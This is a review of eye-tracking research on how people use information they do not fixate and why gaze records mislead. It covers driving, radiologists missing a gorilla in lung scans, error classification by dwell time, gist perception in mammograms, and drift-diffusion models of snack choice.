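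The foveal spot is a place worth looking at for its own sake that also has useful things around it. A defender facing a single opponent with the ball will look at the opponent's hip, because it shows which way the opponent is going. Watching the hip also makes the defender less likely to fall for a head feint and keeps the rest of the opponent's body in view.

When a defender looks at the hip for a full second, an eye tracker could record the same thing whether the hip is a foveal spot, a gaze anchor or a pivot. If it is a foveal spot, the defender is using information from the hip itself. If it is an anchor, the defender may be using only what surrounds the hip, and if it is a pivot, the defender is looking there until there is a reason to look elsewhere. The next saccade may reveal a pivot, but a defender who never finds a reason to look away will look just like one who is using an anchor.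 To tell a foveal spot from an anchor, an experimenter could hide the hip in a video and see whether the defender still guesses the right direction, then hide everything except the hip and try again. A coach who only taught beginners to copy the fixation would risk teaching them to stare at a hip without learning what to watch around it.

### Braking before looking

Driving offers some of the clearest cases of people acting on things they have not yet looked at. In an experiment by Huestegge and Bröcker, reviewed by Vater and colleagues, people detected a traffic hazard 200 to 400 milliseconds before they fixated it. That is longer than the usual delay between a shift of attention and the saccade that follows it. Preparing a response also takes time, so people must have started using information about the hazard even earlier. The hazards appeared in still pictures, and participants did not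 have to control a car at the same time.

Tuhkanen, Pekkanen and colleagues (2019) studied covert attention during steering in *Effects of an Active Visuomotor Steering Task on Covert Attention*. They put 26 people in a driving simulator at a constant 80 kilometers an hour and told them to keep their eyes inside a circle on the road, about two seconds ahead of the car. Every two seconds, shapes like a letter E flashed for half a second at four places around the circle, 7.5 degrees from its center. People pressed a paddle behind the wheel if one of the E's pointed up and to the right. The team excluded any presentation during which the driver's eyes strayed from the circle, and dropped three drivers whose gaze data was poor or who looked away too often.

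The remaining drivers spotted between 73% and 87% of the targets, depending on where the target was and whether the road was straight. They hardly ever pressed the paddle when there was no target. In all of these trials, the gaze record would show a person looking at the road. In bends, people did worse while steering than in a control task with no road and no steering, so covert attention seems to get worse when driving is more demanding. The experimenters could not tell how much of the drop came from steering and how much from the busier picture.

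Other experiments come closer to removing a piece of information and observing the effect. Drivers keep to their lane partly by seeing the road edges out of the corner of the eye, and Vater and colleagues describe an experiment in which drivers kept to their lane less well when the edge markings were missing on one side. People can climb regular stairs with their central vision blocked. When experimenters instead blocked the lower part of their visual field, where they had hardly ever looked directly, people began looking at each step and walked differently.

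Peripheral vision is better for noticing that something has changed than for identifying what it is. In a simulator, drivers could tell from the corner of the eye that a road sign had changed, but they had to look directly at it to know whether it was now a stop sign or a yield sign. Crowding and the loss of fine detail make this limit hard to avoid. A driver who steers around an object without looking at it has evidently used its position, but may not know what it was.

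### What a missing fixation can mean

Experienced drivers look mostly at the road ahead, while novices look around much more. Vater and colleagues doubt that this means experts know less about what is happening at the roadside. They think it more likely that experts get more out of peripheral vision, and novices are indeed slower to notice changes there. But experts may also just be better at keeping their attention on the road, where most of the important things happen on a highway. Fixations alone can't distinguish these explanations, because both predict the same steady gaze.

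Distracted drivers appear to rely more on peripheral vision to stay in their lane, even though they get less information from it. Anger, anxiety and loud music can have similar effects. Mental load also tends to narrow the area that drivers look at, but the narrower gaze does not seem to explain their worse driving. Cooper and colleagues varied gaze and mental load separately in a simulator. Making drivers look over a narrow or a wide stretch of road had no effect on how they drove, and extra mental load improved their lane keeping, for reasons that remain unclear.

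A driver who responds correctly to something they never fixated may be relying on memory and expectation rather than peripheral vision. Experienced drivers can steer this way for a few seconds with no vision at all. A single glance at a pedestrian may also be enough for a driver to keep track of that person peripherally from then on, so the relevant fixation may come well before the moment the researcher is studying. To rule out memory, the experimenter has to change the scene after the last glance. In one such experiment, obstacles suddenly appeared in people's paths as they walked, and they avoided them without looking down.

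It would be just as wrong to assume that people have processed everything they didn't fixate. Vater and colleagues discuss a study in which distracted drivers looked less at billboards and failed to recognize them later. The drivers may never have registered the billboards, or they may have recognized them as billboards from the corner of the eye and ignored them because advertisements don't help with driving. Nobody had tested which explanation was right, and the later memory test can't distinguish between them, because a driver could identify something as a billboard without learning what it advertised.

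A fixation on the object would not have proved that the driver saw it, either. Crash researchers use the term "looked-but-failed-to-see" for errors in which a driver looks toward another road user and pulls out anyway. Until the moment the driver should have braked, the gaze record could match that of a driver who saw the danger.

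## Medical images: looked at and missed, noticed without a search

Radiologists can also look directly at something and fail to see it. They are easier to study than drivers because experimenters can use images whose abnormalities doctors have already located, and then check whether the radiologist's eyes went there.

### The gorilla in the lung scan

In 2013 the psychologists Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search five chest CT scans for lung nodules, small growths that can be an early sign of cancer. A CT scan is a stack of images, each showing one slice of the body, and the radiologist scrolls through it. Without telling the radiologists, the team had put a picture of a gorilla into the last scan. The gorilla was 48 times the size of an average nodule and appeared in five slices. Afterward, the team asked the radiologists three increasingly specific questions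 about what they had noticed, and 20 of the 24 had missed the gorilla.

Eye tracking showed that 12 of the 20 radiologists who missed the gorilla had looked directly at it. Wu and Wolfe (2019), in *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, report that those who missed it spent an average of nearly 6 seconds on the five slices and looked at the gorilla for 329 milliseconds, slightly longer than a reader typically spends on a word. The gorilla was easy to detect in control conditions, so it was not too faint to see.

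Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something fully visible but unexpected while attending to something else. The gorilla refers to an earlier experiment in which people counted basketball passes in a video, and about half failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the scene.

Anyone who assumed from those 12 gaze records that the radiologists noticed everything they looked at would conclude that all 12 had noticed the gorilla. The experimenters could tell otherwise only because they asked. But a radiologist who noticed the gorilla and then forgot it would also count as having missed it, and the answers cannot show whether the gorilla affected the search in ways the radiologists couldn't report. To test for such effects, the team would have to show the same slices without the gorilla and compare search times and the number of nodules found.

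Asking the radiologists where they had looked would not have helped. In another experiment that Wu and Wolfe describe, people viewed a scene for three seconds and then clicked on 12 places where they thought their eyes had rested. They were no more accurate than when they guessed where somebody else would have looked.

The study provides little evidence about ordinary diagnostic skill. A radiologist looking for small, round, white spots has good reason to ignore a large, dissimilar shape that does not occur in lungs. The radiologists found more nodules than 25 people without medical training, all of whom missed the gorilla. The radiologists' miss rate for the gorilla, 20 out of 24, is also not an error rate for real cases. *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* puts errors at about 4% in typical practice, where most images are normal, and cites a classic finding of 33% for films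 that contain an abnormality.

In an experiment closer to medical practice, Williams and colleagues asked 50 radiologists to look for lung nodules in seven chest scans, the last of which also showed a large breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Of the radiologists, 66% did not report the mass and 30% did not report the lymph nodes. In their review *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024) suggest that more radiologists missed the mass than the lymph nodes because the mass lay outside the chest wall and they were searching inside it.

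### Whether experts notice more

Expertise could make people more or less likely to notice something unexpected. Experts find the main task easier, so they may have attention to spare, but they have also learned what to ignore. In the lung-scan study, four of 24 radiologists and none of the 25 untrained people noticed the gorilla, a difference too small to settle the question. In an online survey, 699 anesthesiologists and trainees reviewed a case whose chest X-ray had a gorilla's head hidden in the shadow of the heart. Thirty-four reported it, and experience made little difference.

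Robson and Tangen (2023), in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, found a case where experts did worse than novices. They asked 40 fingerprint analysts and 40 novices to judge whether pairs of prints matched, and put a gorilla into one print of the last pair. For half of the participants, the gorilla was small and near the edge. Six of 20 experts and four of 20 novices noticed it, a difference that could easily be chance. For the other half, the gorilla covered most of the print and looked like ridges thickened by extra pressure. Nine of 20 novices noticed it, but only two of 20 experts did, even though the experts spent about twice as long on the pair.

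Analysts learn to disregard differences in pressure, since the same finger can leave a light print or a heavy one. They were right on 93% of all the pairs and novices on 69%, so the analysts may have missed the gorilla because they were good at the task. Everyone was thinking aloud during the comparisons. The result is fragile, however, because the difference between the groups is no longer statistically reliable if only people who mentioned the gorilla before the follow-up questions count as having noticed it.

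Hults and colleagues found 14 articles on inattentional blindness in medicine and judged that many of them did not clearly measure it. A test of inattentional blindness needs a completely unexpected object, and people who have spotted one oddity may start looking for others. Even the scan with the breast mass has this problem, because it contained two unexpected findings. Another study counted nursing students as having noticed a patient's decline if they looked at the relevant vital signs. Hults and colleagues objected that fixation is a poor substitute for noticing, since people can look at something without noticing it, as the study with the lung-scan gorilla had shown.

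### Three types of missed lesion

Missing a nodule during a search for nodules isn't inattentional blindness, because the radiologist expects that there may be one. In the 1970s, Harold Kundel, Calvin Nodine and their colleagues used eye tracking to sort such misses into three types. In a search error, the radiologist never fixates the nodule. In a recognition error, the radiologist fixates it briefly but doesn't recognize it as suspicious. In a decision error, the radiologist looks at it for longer, apparently considers it, and wrongly decides that it is normal.

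Researchers sort the misses by drawing a region around each nodule and adding up the time the radiologist's eyes spend inside it, called the dwell time. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* (Brunyé, Drew and colleagues, 2019) describes the original rule, which counted a fixation if it fell within 2.8 degrees of the nodule and used a dwell time of 600 milliseconds to separate recognition errors from decision errors. Later studies often use a cut-off of one second.

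Manning, Ethell and Donovan (2004), in *Detection or decision errors*, tracked the eyes of four radiologists as they searched chest X-rays. Donovan and Litchfield (2013), in *Looking for cancer*, did the same with ten experts, most of them radiologists, and 30 less experienced people. In both studies, the experts had fixated most or all of the nodules they missed:

| Study | Cut-off | Search errors | Recognition errors | Decision errors |
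|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kundel, Nodine and Carmody (1978) | 0.6 seconds | 30% | 25% | 45% |
| Manning and colleagues | 1 second | 0% | 35% | 65% |
| Donovan and Litchfield, experts only | 1 second | 17% | 48% | 35% |

The proportions also depend on the kind of image. According to *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation*, decision errors are less common in lung CT than in chest X-rays, and search errors almost disappear when radiologists watch a simulated flight through the colon. The proportions also vary with how people search. Some radiologists reading CT scans ("drillers") keep their eyes on one part of the lung while scrolling quickly through the slices, and others ("scanners") look around each slice before moving on. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance in lung cancer* reports that search errors account for 60% of misses for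 scanners and 30% for drillers.

### The circularity in dwell time

The three types of error are named after mental events, but the eye tracker measures only where the eyes point and for how long. Manning and colleagues found that radiologists had looked for more than a second at 65% of the nodules they missed, and concluded that most misses were failures of interpretation. This conclusion assumes that anyone who looks at a nodule for more than a second has recognized it as a possible nodule. It would therefore be circular to cite the high share of "decision errors" as evidence that radiologists recognize most of the nodules they miss.

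Moving the cut-off from 600 milliseconds to a second turns some decision errors into recognition errors, although nothing about the radiologists has changed. The gorilla illustrates the same problem. Wu and Wolfe class most of the misses as recognition errors and think it very unlikely that any were decision errors. The short dwell time fits, but this classification rests largely on common sense, since few people would recognize a gorilla and decide it wasn't worth mentioning. Under the cut-off rule, a blank two-second stare at the gorilla would have counted as a decision error.

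Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021), in *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"*, add that different abnormalities take different amounts of time to recognize, so no single cut-off can be right for all of them. An older experiment suggests that the usual ones may be too long for nodules. Carmody, Nodine and Kundel (1981), in *Finding lung nodules with and without comparative visual scanning*, had three experienced readers fixate a marked spot on a chest X-ray, flashed the image for 60 to 480 milliseconds, and asked whether there was a nodule at that spot. Detection stopped improving after 180 milliseconds, at about 84%. With the faintest nodules, they detected only about half even in the longest flashes. A radiologist who looks at a nodule for 500 milliseconds may therefore have already gotten all that a direct look can provide, yet either cut-off would class a miss as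 a failure to recognize it. (The readers knew exactly where to look, which probably made them faster.)

Carmody's group thought the remaining information came from comparing a suspicious spot with normal anatomy elsewhere in the image. When four other radiologists searched freely, the group counted how often they fixated a nodule, looked at least 5 degrees away and then came back. The radiologists did this for 19% of the nodules they reported with high confidence, 83% of those they reported with low confidence, and 86% of those they fixated but did not report. On films without a nodule, such returns to any spot happened less than once per viewing.

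This is better evidence than dwell time alone. The team made the nodule films by adding an artificial nodule to two normal X-rays. The anatomy was therefore the same with and without the nodule, so the nodule itself must have drawn the eyes back. The missed nodules also attracted about as many comparisons as the ones radiologists reported hesitantly, as one would expect if the radiologists had considered and rejected them. But the radiologists could still have returned to a spot that looked odd without ever thinking of it as a nodule.

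Spoken reports offer a check that doesn't depend on gaze. Adamo and colleagues describe an experiment on "satisfaction of search", the tendency to miss a second abnormality after finding a first. Radiologists talked through their search of chest X-rays. Going by what they said, fewer of the misses were decision errors than dwell time had suggested. But they also made fewer errors of this kind when they talked, an example of reactivity.

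Calling a miss a "search error" also involves an inference. A nodule outside the chosen region counts as one the radiologist never looked at, although people can detect some nodules with peripheral vision. In an earlier study by Carmody's group, which Wu and Wolfe review, detection in a 300-millisecond flash fell by half when the nodule was 5 degrees from the point of gaze. A radiologist could notice a spot from that distance and dismiss it without looking at it directly, and the miss would still count as a search error.

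Despite these problems, gaze is a good guide to where radiologists find small nodules. Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication, reports on a lung CT study in which 990 of 992 correctly detected nodules were close to a point where the radiologist had looked. Long dwell times can be useful even if nobody knows what they mean. Radiologists performed better when Kundel's group showed them the places they had dwelt on without reporting anything and let them look again. The review of lung cancer detection puts the gain from such feedback at 16%, though Wu and Wolfe note that eye-movement feedback has not always helped in other settings.

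### Half a second with a mammogram

Radiologists sometimes say that they know a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) is bad as soon as it appears. The psychologist Karla Evans and her colleagues tested whether these hunches were real. In a first set of experiments, which *Finding cancer in mammograms* describes, they showed radiologists mammograms of both breasts for between 250 milliseconds and 2 seconds and asked whether anything was abnormal. They measured performance with d′, which compares how often people say "abnormal" when they should (the hit rate) and when they shouldn't (the false-alarm rate):

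d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts each proportion into a number of standard deviations. Someone guessing scores 0, and someone who says "abnormal" to 69% of the abnormal cases and 31% of the normal ones scores about 1. The radiologists scored about 0.7 after 250 milliseconds and up to about 1 after 2 seconds. Novices did no better than chance.

The team also showed mammograms for half a second and then asked the radiologists to mark the abnormality on a blank outline of the breasts. The radiologists could tell normal from abnormal, but their marks were no more accurate than chance. Wu and Wolfe add that the marks were no better even when the radiologists were confident that the image was abnormal, which makes it unlikely that they had happened to look at the lesion on some trials.

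Evans, Haygood and colleagues (2016), in *A half-second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases*, looked for the source of the signal. The radiologists averaged about 20 years' experience, according to BWH Bulletin's *Radiologists Detect Breast Cancer in 'Blink of an Eye'* (2016). Half of the images showed signs of cancer, and the radiologists judged whether each woman should come back for further examination. Wolfe, who worked on the study, told WBUR (2016) that they got about 75% right, but that nobody should screen patients this way. The paper's summary gives a d′ of about 1, which corresponds to 69% correct for someone with no bias toward either answer.

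The radiologists also beat chance when they saw only the opposite breast, which had no visible signs of cancer, so they could not have been relying on a glimpse of the lesion. They were also not just comparing the two breasts or judging tissue density, a known risk factor. Wu and Wolfe think the texture of the tissue is abnormal in some way that experts have learned to detect.

Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018), in *Radiologists can detect the 'gist' of breast cancer before any overt signs of cancer appear*, also used earlier mammograms, which had passed as normal but came from women later diagnosed with cancer. The 23 radiologists did better than chance even on the mammograms that showed no visible signs of cancer in hindsight.

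A record of fixations would not contain the information used in these judgments. A quarter of a second is too short for a voluntary eye movement, so the record would show a single fixation, in about the same place for a normal breast as for an abnormal one. Half a second allows one or two more at most. When the image shows the opposite breast, there is no lesion to fixate, so even a perfect eye tracker could not show what made the radiologist suspicious. The same limit applies to medical models trained on radiologists' gaze.

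A longer look produces a longer gaze record, but it does not seem to make radiologists' first impressions more accurate. *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse* reports that these impressions were about as accurate after half a second as with unlimited time. Untrained people did no better than chance with either viewing time, so the radiologists were probably not relying on an obvious difference between the sets of images.

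### How strong the first impression is

The signal in any one judgment is weak. In *Reliability of radiologists' first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, 39 radiologists rated the same mammograms twice, seeing each for half a second. Only 13 agreed with their own earlier ratings closely enough to meet the study's minimum for reliability, 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement between different radiologists was only 0.31. Averaging many such ratings can still reveal a real signal.

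Results also conflict on whether a glimpse is enough to locate an abnormality. *Exploring the effect of context and expertise on attention* reports that radiologists could locate a mass after 250 milliseconds. In the study's own experiment, a nodule on one side of a briefly shown chest X-ray drew radiologists' attention to that side, even though the nodule was irrelevant to their task. It did not draw the attention of untrained people. The results may conflict because the lesions differed. Evans's first experiments used subtle abnormalities that are hard to find even with unlimited time. A more distinct lesion could attract covert attention within a fraction of a second, and the first eye movement would then follow.

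Kundel and Nodine had similarly proposed that experts first take in the whole image, and that this first impression then guides their eyes. In support, their group found that radiologists fixated 57% of cancers in mammograms within one second. But a radiologist could also reach a lesion that quickly by searching fast, and the pattern did not appear in chest X-rays, where Donovan and Litchfield found that people fixated only 33% of nodules within a second. Experts took an average of 3.3 seconds to reach a nodule and complete novices took 3.8, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups spent about the same amount of time looking at the nodules, but the experts correctly reported 73% of them and the novices 44%.

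## Choosing between two snacks: measuring the weight of what is not looked at

Readers, drivers and radiologists all use information from things they are not looking at, but it is hard to say how much weight they give it. This is easier to estimate in a simple choice, such as one between two snacks. If researchers know how much a person likes each snack and where the person looked before choosing, they can estimate how much weight the person gave to the snack they were not looking at.

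In the usual version of the experiment, hungry volunteers rate several dozen snacks one at a time. They then see pairs of snacks side by side, take as long as they like, and press a key for the one they would rather eat. At the end they get the snack they chose on one randomly picked trial, so they have a reason to choose honestly. People mostly pick the snack they rated higher, but they also favor the one they look at longer and the one they are looking at just before pressing the key.

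### The attentional drift-diffusion model

In 2010, Krajbich, Armel and Rangel explained these habits with the attentional drift-diffusion model. It adds gaze to an older account of quick decisions, in which a person gathers noisy evidence about two options until there is enough in favor of one. The evidence is a running total that starts near 0 and changes partly according to how much the person values each snack and partly at random. If the total reaches +1 first, the person chooses the snack on the left, and if it reaches −1 first, the one on the right. When the person values the two snacks about equally, the choice takes longer because the total doesn't tend strongly in either direction.

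The average rate of change is called the drift, and in this model it depends on where the person is looking:

drift while looking left = d(V_left − θV_right)

drift while looking right = d(θV_left − V_right)

V_left and V_right are the person's ratings of the two snacks, and d sets the overall speed. θ is the weight given to the snack the person is not looking at. If θ is 1, both snacks count in full wherever the person looks. If θ is 0, a snack counts only while the person is looking at it. If θ is between 0 and 1, looking at a snack the person likes shifts the choice toward it.

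If the person spends a share g of their looking time on the left snack, the drift averages out to

average drift = d[g(V_left − θV_right) + (1 − g)(θV_left − V_right)]

The eye tracker measures g and the ratings give the two values, but researchers have to estimate θ. They search for the θ that makes the model's choices and decision times most like the person's, so the estimate is only as good as the model.

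### Hiding the other snack

An estimate of θ does not show whether people see the other snack in peripheral vision or just remember it. Eum, Dolbier and Rangel (2023), in *Peripheral Visual Information Halves Attentional Choice Biases*, tested the effect of removing the peripheral view. Fifty people rated 60 snacks and made at least 360 choices each. For half the choices, both snacks stayed on the screen. For the other half, a gaze-contingent display showed each snack only while the person looked inside its box, much as the mouse-tracking method Mouselab hides whatever a person is not inspecting.

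| Result in the experiment by Eum and colleagues | Both snacks visible | Unfixated snack hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the unfixated snack (θ) | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| Likelihood of choosing the last-fixated snack over the other, at equal ratings | 2.5 times | 5 times |
| Choices of the higher-rated snack | 86.5% | 87.6% |
| First looks that went to the left | 76% | 80% |

Hiding the other snack roughly doubled the advantage of the one people looked at last. It also slowed decisions by about 520 milliseconds, but didn't make them reliably better or worse. People may have made up for the missing view by looking longer. Each fixation lasted about 165 milliseconds longer, which accounts for nearly all of the delay, since people made about three fixations per choice. They also gave the better snack a larger share of their looking time, which in the model makes it more likely to be chosen.

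The longer fixations do not seem to explain the doubling. The team simulated choices using θ from the hidden condition, but looking times and other settings from the visible condition. This reproduced most of the increase in the bias. When they kept θ from the visible condition and used the longer looking times, the bias hardly changed.

The team analyzed the first 25 people freely, then repeated the chosen analyses on the other 25. With both snacks visible, the two groups had nearly the same θ, 0.54 and 0.51. With one hidden, the estimates were 0.38 and 0.20, so the pooled figure of 0.29 is much less certain. The drop in θ between conditions is more certain, with a 95% interval of 0.12 to 0.35.

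Eum and colleagues suggest that shopping websites that show one product at a time may leave people more open to eye-catching packaging than a supermarket shelf does. That is plausible, but their volunteers chose between only two snacks and could bring back the hidden one just by moving their eyes, whereas an online shopper may have to click through a list.

### Opposite predictions from the same gaze record

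A constructed example shows how much θ can matter. Suppose that a person rates the snack on the left 3 and the one on the right 4, and spends 65% of their looking time on the left one, which is the worse of the two. In units of d, the average drift is

with θ = 0.52: 0.65(3 − 0.52 × 4) + 0.35(0.52 × 3 − 4) ≈ −0.26

with θ = 0.29: 0.65(3 − 0.29 × 4) + 0.35(0.29 × 3 − 4) ≈ +0.10

A negative drift favors the snack on the right. With the first weight, the person will probably choose the better snack despite looking at it less, but with the second they will probably choose the worse one. The ratings and the gaze record are the same in both cases, so they are not enough to predict the choice.

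The prediction reverses at a θ of about 0.35, and people can fall on either side of that value even with both snacks in view. In the 2010 data, individual estimates varied widely around an average of 0.52, while the model's best fit to the group as a whole had a θ of 0.3. Two people with the same liking for each snack and the same looking times could therefore still lean toward different choices.

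### What comes from memory and what from the periphery

If people used only what was on the screen, θ should have been zero when the other snack was hidden. It was probably higher because people who had looked at both boxes remembered what each contained and could go on comparing the two. Eum and colleagues point to an experiment by Weilbächer and colleagues in which people had to recall both options while they decided. The weight of the unfixated option was 0.12 there, compared with 0.42 when the options were visible.

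Subtracting 0.29 from 0.52 gives only a rough estimate of what peripheral vision contributes, because people may try harder to remember a snack when they know it will disappear. The fitted model also assumes that a person knows the value of both snacks from the start, but in the hidden condition they cannot know what is in the other box during the first look. The estimate of 0.29 therefore mixes a period when the other snack could not have counted with later ones when it probably counted for more.

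Before they first moved their eyes, people probably could tell little about which snack was better. Peripheral vision probably helped mainly later, perhaps by reminding them of a snack they had already seen. In each trial, they first looked at the center of the screen for at least half a second. If they could judge both snacks from there, their first look should have gone to the better one more often than chance when both were visible. It did not, and most people started on the left. However, a strong habit of starting on the left could have hidden a weak early preference.

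Monkeys can do better with simpler options. In *Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values*, two monkeys chose between options whose two qualities appeared as separate bars. When one option was better in both qualities, one monkey looked at it first on 76.5% of trials and the other on 68.5%, so they must have evaluated the bars before looking at them. They were worse at this when they had to weigh one quality against the other. Photographs of packaged snacks may be harder to judge in peripheral vision because of crowding.

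Eum and colleagues also cite some evidence from earlier work, in which people with a narrower spread of attention were more biased toward what they looked at, as one would expect if they took in less of the other option.

### Whether looking affects the choice

In the model, gaze influences choice, but people may also look at a snack because they have already chosen it. Moving the eyes is usually faster than pressing a key, so someone who has decided can look at the chosen snack before pressing the key. That last look would then predict the choice without having influenced it.

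*Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice* tests this idea using data from six earlier food-choice studies. One test follows from subtracting the two drift equations:

drift while looking left − drift while looking right = d(1 − θ)(V_left + V_right)

The effect of gaze should therefore grow with the combined value of the snacks, and be twice as large for two snacks rated 4 as for two rated 2. But in the four datasets suitable for this test, the bias toward the snack looked at last was no stronger for well-liked pairs, and in some it was weaker.

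The model also predicts that when people choose the snack they rated lower, they will usually have spent extra time looking at it, because the extra looking offsets its lower rating. The reanalysis found no such extra time in any of the studies. Noise in the ratings could make this test less reliable, because a choice that contradicts someone's earlier rating may still match what they want at that moment.

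In an alternative model, gaze has no effect on the decision, and people look toward the chosen snack once they have decided. This model reproduces the bias toward the last-fixated snack. It also fits the finding that in the 200 milliseconds after pressing the key, people are even more likely to be looking at the snack they chose.

But this alternative cannot explain everything either. On trials with two or three looks, people who looked longer at the first snack were more likely to choose it, although they had presumably not decided yet. A combination of the two models also failed to match all of the data. Gaze probably both influences and follows the decision, but no model yet correctly captures how much it does each.

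If some looks come after the decision, a model in which every look influences the choice will overestimate the effect of gaze and underestimate θ. In the constructed example, a θ of 1 would give an average drift of −1, strongly favoring the better snack however the person divided their looking time. Looks after the decision could also partly explain the difference between Eum and colleagues' two conditions. Last fixations were 191 milliseconds longer when the other snack was hidden, and people may have spent some of that time looking at a snack they had already chosen.

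### Controlling where people look

Experimenters can test whether gaze affects choice by controlling where people look and for how long. *A Meta-Analysis on the Effect of Visual Attention on Choice* (Bhatnagar and Orquin, 2022) combined studies in which people chose between two options and should have picked each half the time if attention had no effect. When experimenters showed one option for longer, people chose it 54.1% of the time. When experimenters controlled which option people looked at last, people chose that option 53.2% of the time. Controlling which option they looked at first made no reliable difference (50.7%). The analysis found slight publication bias, and correcting for it slightly reduces these effects.

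So gaze influences choice, but only by a few percentage points. That is much less than a θ of 0.3 would imply, since it discounts the unfixated option by 70%. The small effect fits the suggestion that part of the usual link between gaze and choice arises after people have decided.

Moving the eyes to an option may affect choice, in addition to seeing it for longer. *Eye Movements in Risky Choice* describes an experiment by Shimojo and colleagues in which people judged which of two faces was more attractive. Making them turn their eyes to one face more often shifted their preference toward it by about 10%. Showing them one face for longer without eye movements did not shift their preference.

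In a newer experiment, reported in *Exploiting the dynamics of gaze to modulate the evaluation of risky prospects*, Le Pelley and Newell (2026) tried to change how people value a gamble. They offered 217 people a choice between a sure number of points and a 50% chance of a larger number. On each main trial, the computer treated one option as the target. Once a person had looked at the target for at least 750 milliseconds and at the other option for at least 250, both options disappeared and a message told the person to choose. About 88% of these trials ended with the person looking at the target.

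After every choice, the computer made the chosen option a little worse and the other a little better, until the person had no clear preference. When the sure option was the target, people valued a certain 100 points as much as a 50% chance of 283. When the gamble was the target, a 50% chance of 266 was enough. On average, they spent less time overall on the target (746 milliseconds) than on the other option (919), so the effect seems to depend on which option they looked at last. When one option was clearly better, they almost always chose it, which suggests that they had taken in both.

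However, the timing of the message depended on each person's own eye movements. If people look at whichever option they are starting to prefer, the message would appear when they were already leaning toward the target, even if looking had no effect. Experiments in which the computer controls how long each option is shown avoid this problem, and the meta-analysis found an effect of looking in those experiments too.

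Looking at an option may influence choice by bringing its attributes to mind. Yang and Bhatia (2026), in *Dynamic attribute activation explains gaze biases in choice*, combined eye tracking with thinking aloud in three studies and found that looking at an option made people think of attributes associated with it. Looking had a weaker effect on choice when those attributes conflicted with the person's goal. If this is right, looking at a chocolate bar could make one person think of its taste and another of its calories, with opposite effects on what they choose.

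### Product details that people never look at

Products often come with more details, such as prices, ingredients and health labels, than a shopper has time to look at. Researchers often assume that people take in these details one at a time by looking directly at them, and so must choose between deciding quickly and deciding well. Perkovic, Schoemann and colleagues (2022), in *Covert attention leads to fast and accurate decision-making*, reanalyzed five published studies to see whether people's choices also depended on details they had not looked at.

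Most participants used some unfixated attributes to pick the best option or rule out the worst, although nobody had told them to. They did this more when the information was large or visually striking and therefore easy to recognize in peripheral vision.

People who used covert attention also decided faster, possibly because they could process several pieces of information at once. But large, clear labels could make a choice easier in other ways, so the link with speed does not prove that covert attention sped up the decisions. Changing an attribute that a person had not looked at would be a stronger test.

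### Letters flashed during a choice

None of these experiments measured covert attention while people were choosing. *Covert attention is flexibly allocated in value-guided choice* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2025) measured it during choices by briefly flashing letters where people might be attending. If someone can report a letter that appeared away from their gaze, they were probably attending to that place.

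The 31 participants chose between two patches of orange and cyan dots, and the patch with more dots of a target color was worth more. A third patch contained no dots and was irrelevant to the choice. After a participant had looked at one option for 220 milliseconds, a letter appeared at each of the three locations for 150 milliseconds. The participant then finished choosing and reported any letters they had seen. In some blocks the option the participant wasn't looking at stayed visible, and in others the computer hid it, as in the snack experiment.

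People reported more letters from the unfixated option than from the irrelevant patch. They were looking at neither, so their covert attention must have favored the location that mattered for the choice. They paid less attention to the unfixated option when it was hidden. They also reported its letter more often when that option was more valuable than the one they were looking at, even after the team accounted for the letter's distance from the point of gaze.

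This is a problem for any model with a fixed θ, because the weight of the unfixated option may increase with its value. In the constructed example, suppose the better snack attracts more covert attention, so θ is 0.6 while the person looks at the worse snack and 0.4 while they look at the better one. The average drift becomes −0.59 instead of −0.26, so the person is much more likely to choose the better snack, even though the gaze record is the same.

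Covert attention also seemed to affect the choices. People usually favored the option they had looked at last, but less so on trials where they correctly reported the letter at the other option. This is a correlation, and people may have been more alert on those trials. The letters may also have drawn attention to places that people would otherwise have ignored, though that would not by itself explain why they noticed more letters at the relevant option. And since people reported the letters only after choosing, they may have seen some of the missed letters and forgotten them.

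The same group's 2026 follow-up, *Bidirectional links between covert attention and value-guided choice* (later revised as *Covert attention dynamically shapes decision making*), reports that more valuable options attracted covert attention, which in turn changed how people valued the options and what they chose. Covert attention and direct looking had separate and competing effects on the choice. If so, a long look at one option may influence the choice less than it seems to, because the person is covertly attending to the other option at the same time.

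### Signals from the pupils and tiny eye movements

Letter probes give people an extra task, so researchers have looked for signs of covert attention that don't require a report. One sign is that the pupil, which shrinks briefly when something flashes on a screen, shrinks more if the person was attending to where the flash appeared.

*Imaging the spatiotemporal dynamics of covert attention with a pupillometric probing paradigm* (Naber, Savva and colleagues, 2026) used this response to map attention as it moved. In the first experiment, 34 people kept their eyes on the center of a screen while shifting attention from one place in the periphery to another about 11 degrees away. On each trial, a patterned patch flashed at a random moment somewhere around or between the two places. The pupil responses suggested that attention began to move about 120 milliseconds after the cue and arrived at about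 280 milliseconds, passing through the space in between.

The maps average more than 70,000 trials, so they cannot show where one person attended during a single choice. The team estimated the times partly by eye and calls them rough. Pupils respond more strongly to flashes near the point of gaze whether or not the person is attending there, so the team had to subtract this effect. Doing so would be harder in a snack experiment, where every eye movement changes the distance between the flash and the point of gaze. The flashes may also distract people and slow the shift of attention.

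Measuring microsaccades, by contrast, requires no flashes. Microsaccades are tiny, jerky movements that the eyes make two or three times a second while a person tries to look at one spot. Their direction sometimes follows covert attention, so a precise enough eye tracker might reveal that a person looking at one thing is attending to another.

Ryan, Keane and Wallis (2019), in *Microsaccades and covert attention*, tried this in a task closer to everyday life than the usual cueing experiment. Sixteen people looked at a central cross while using the keyboard to keep two moving lines, one on each side of the screen, inside their target zones. The direction of a microsaccade was related to the side on which the person next responded but not to whether the response was correct, even though people might be expected to respond better on the side they are attending to. The team inferred where attention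 had been only from the side of the response, so they would have missed any shift of attention that did not lead to a key press.

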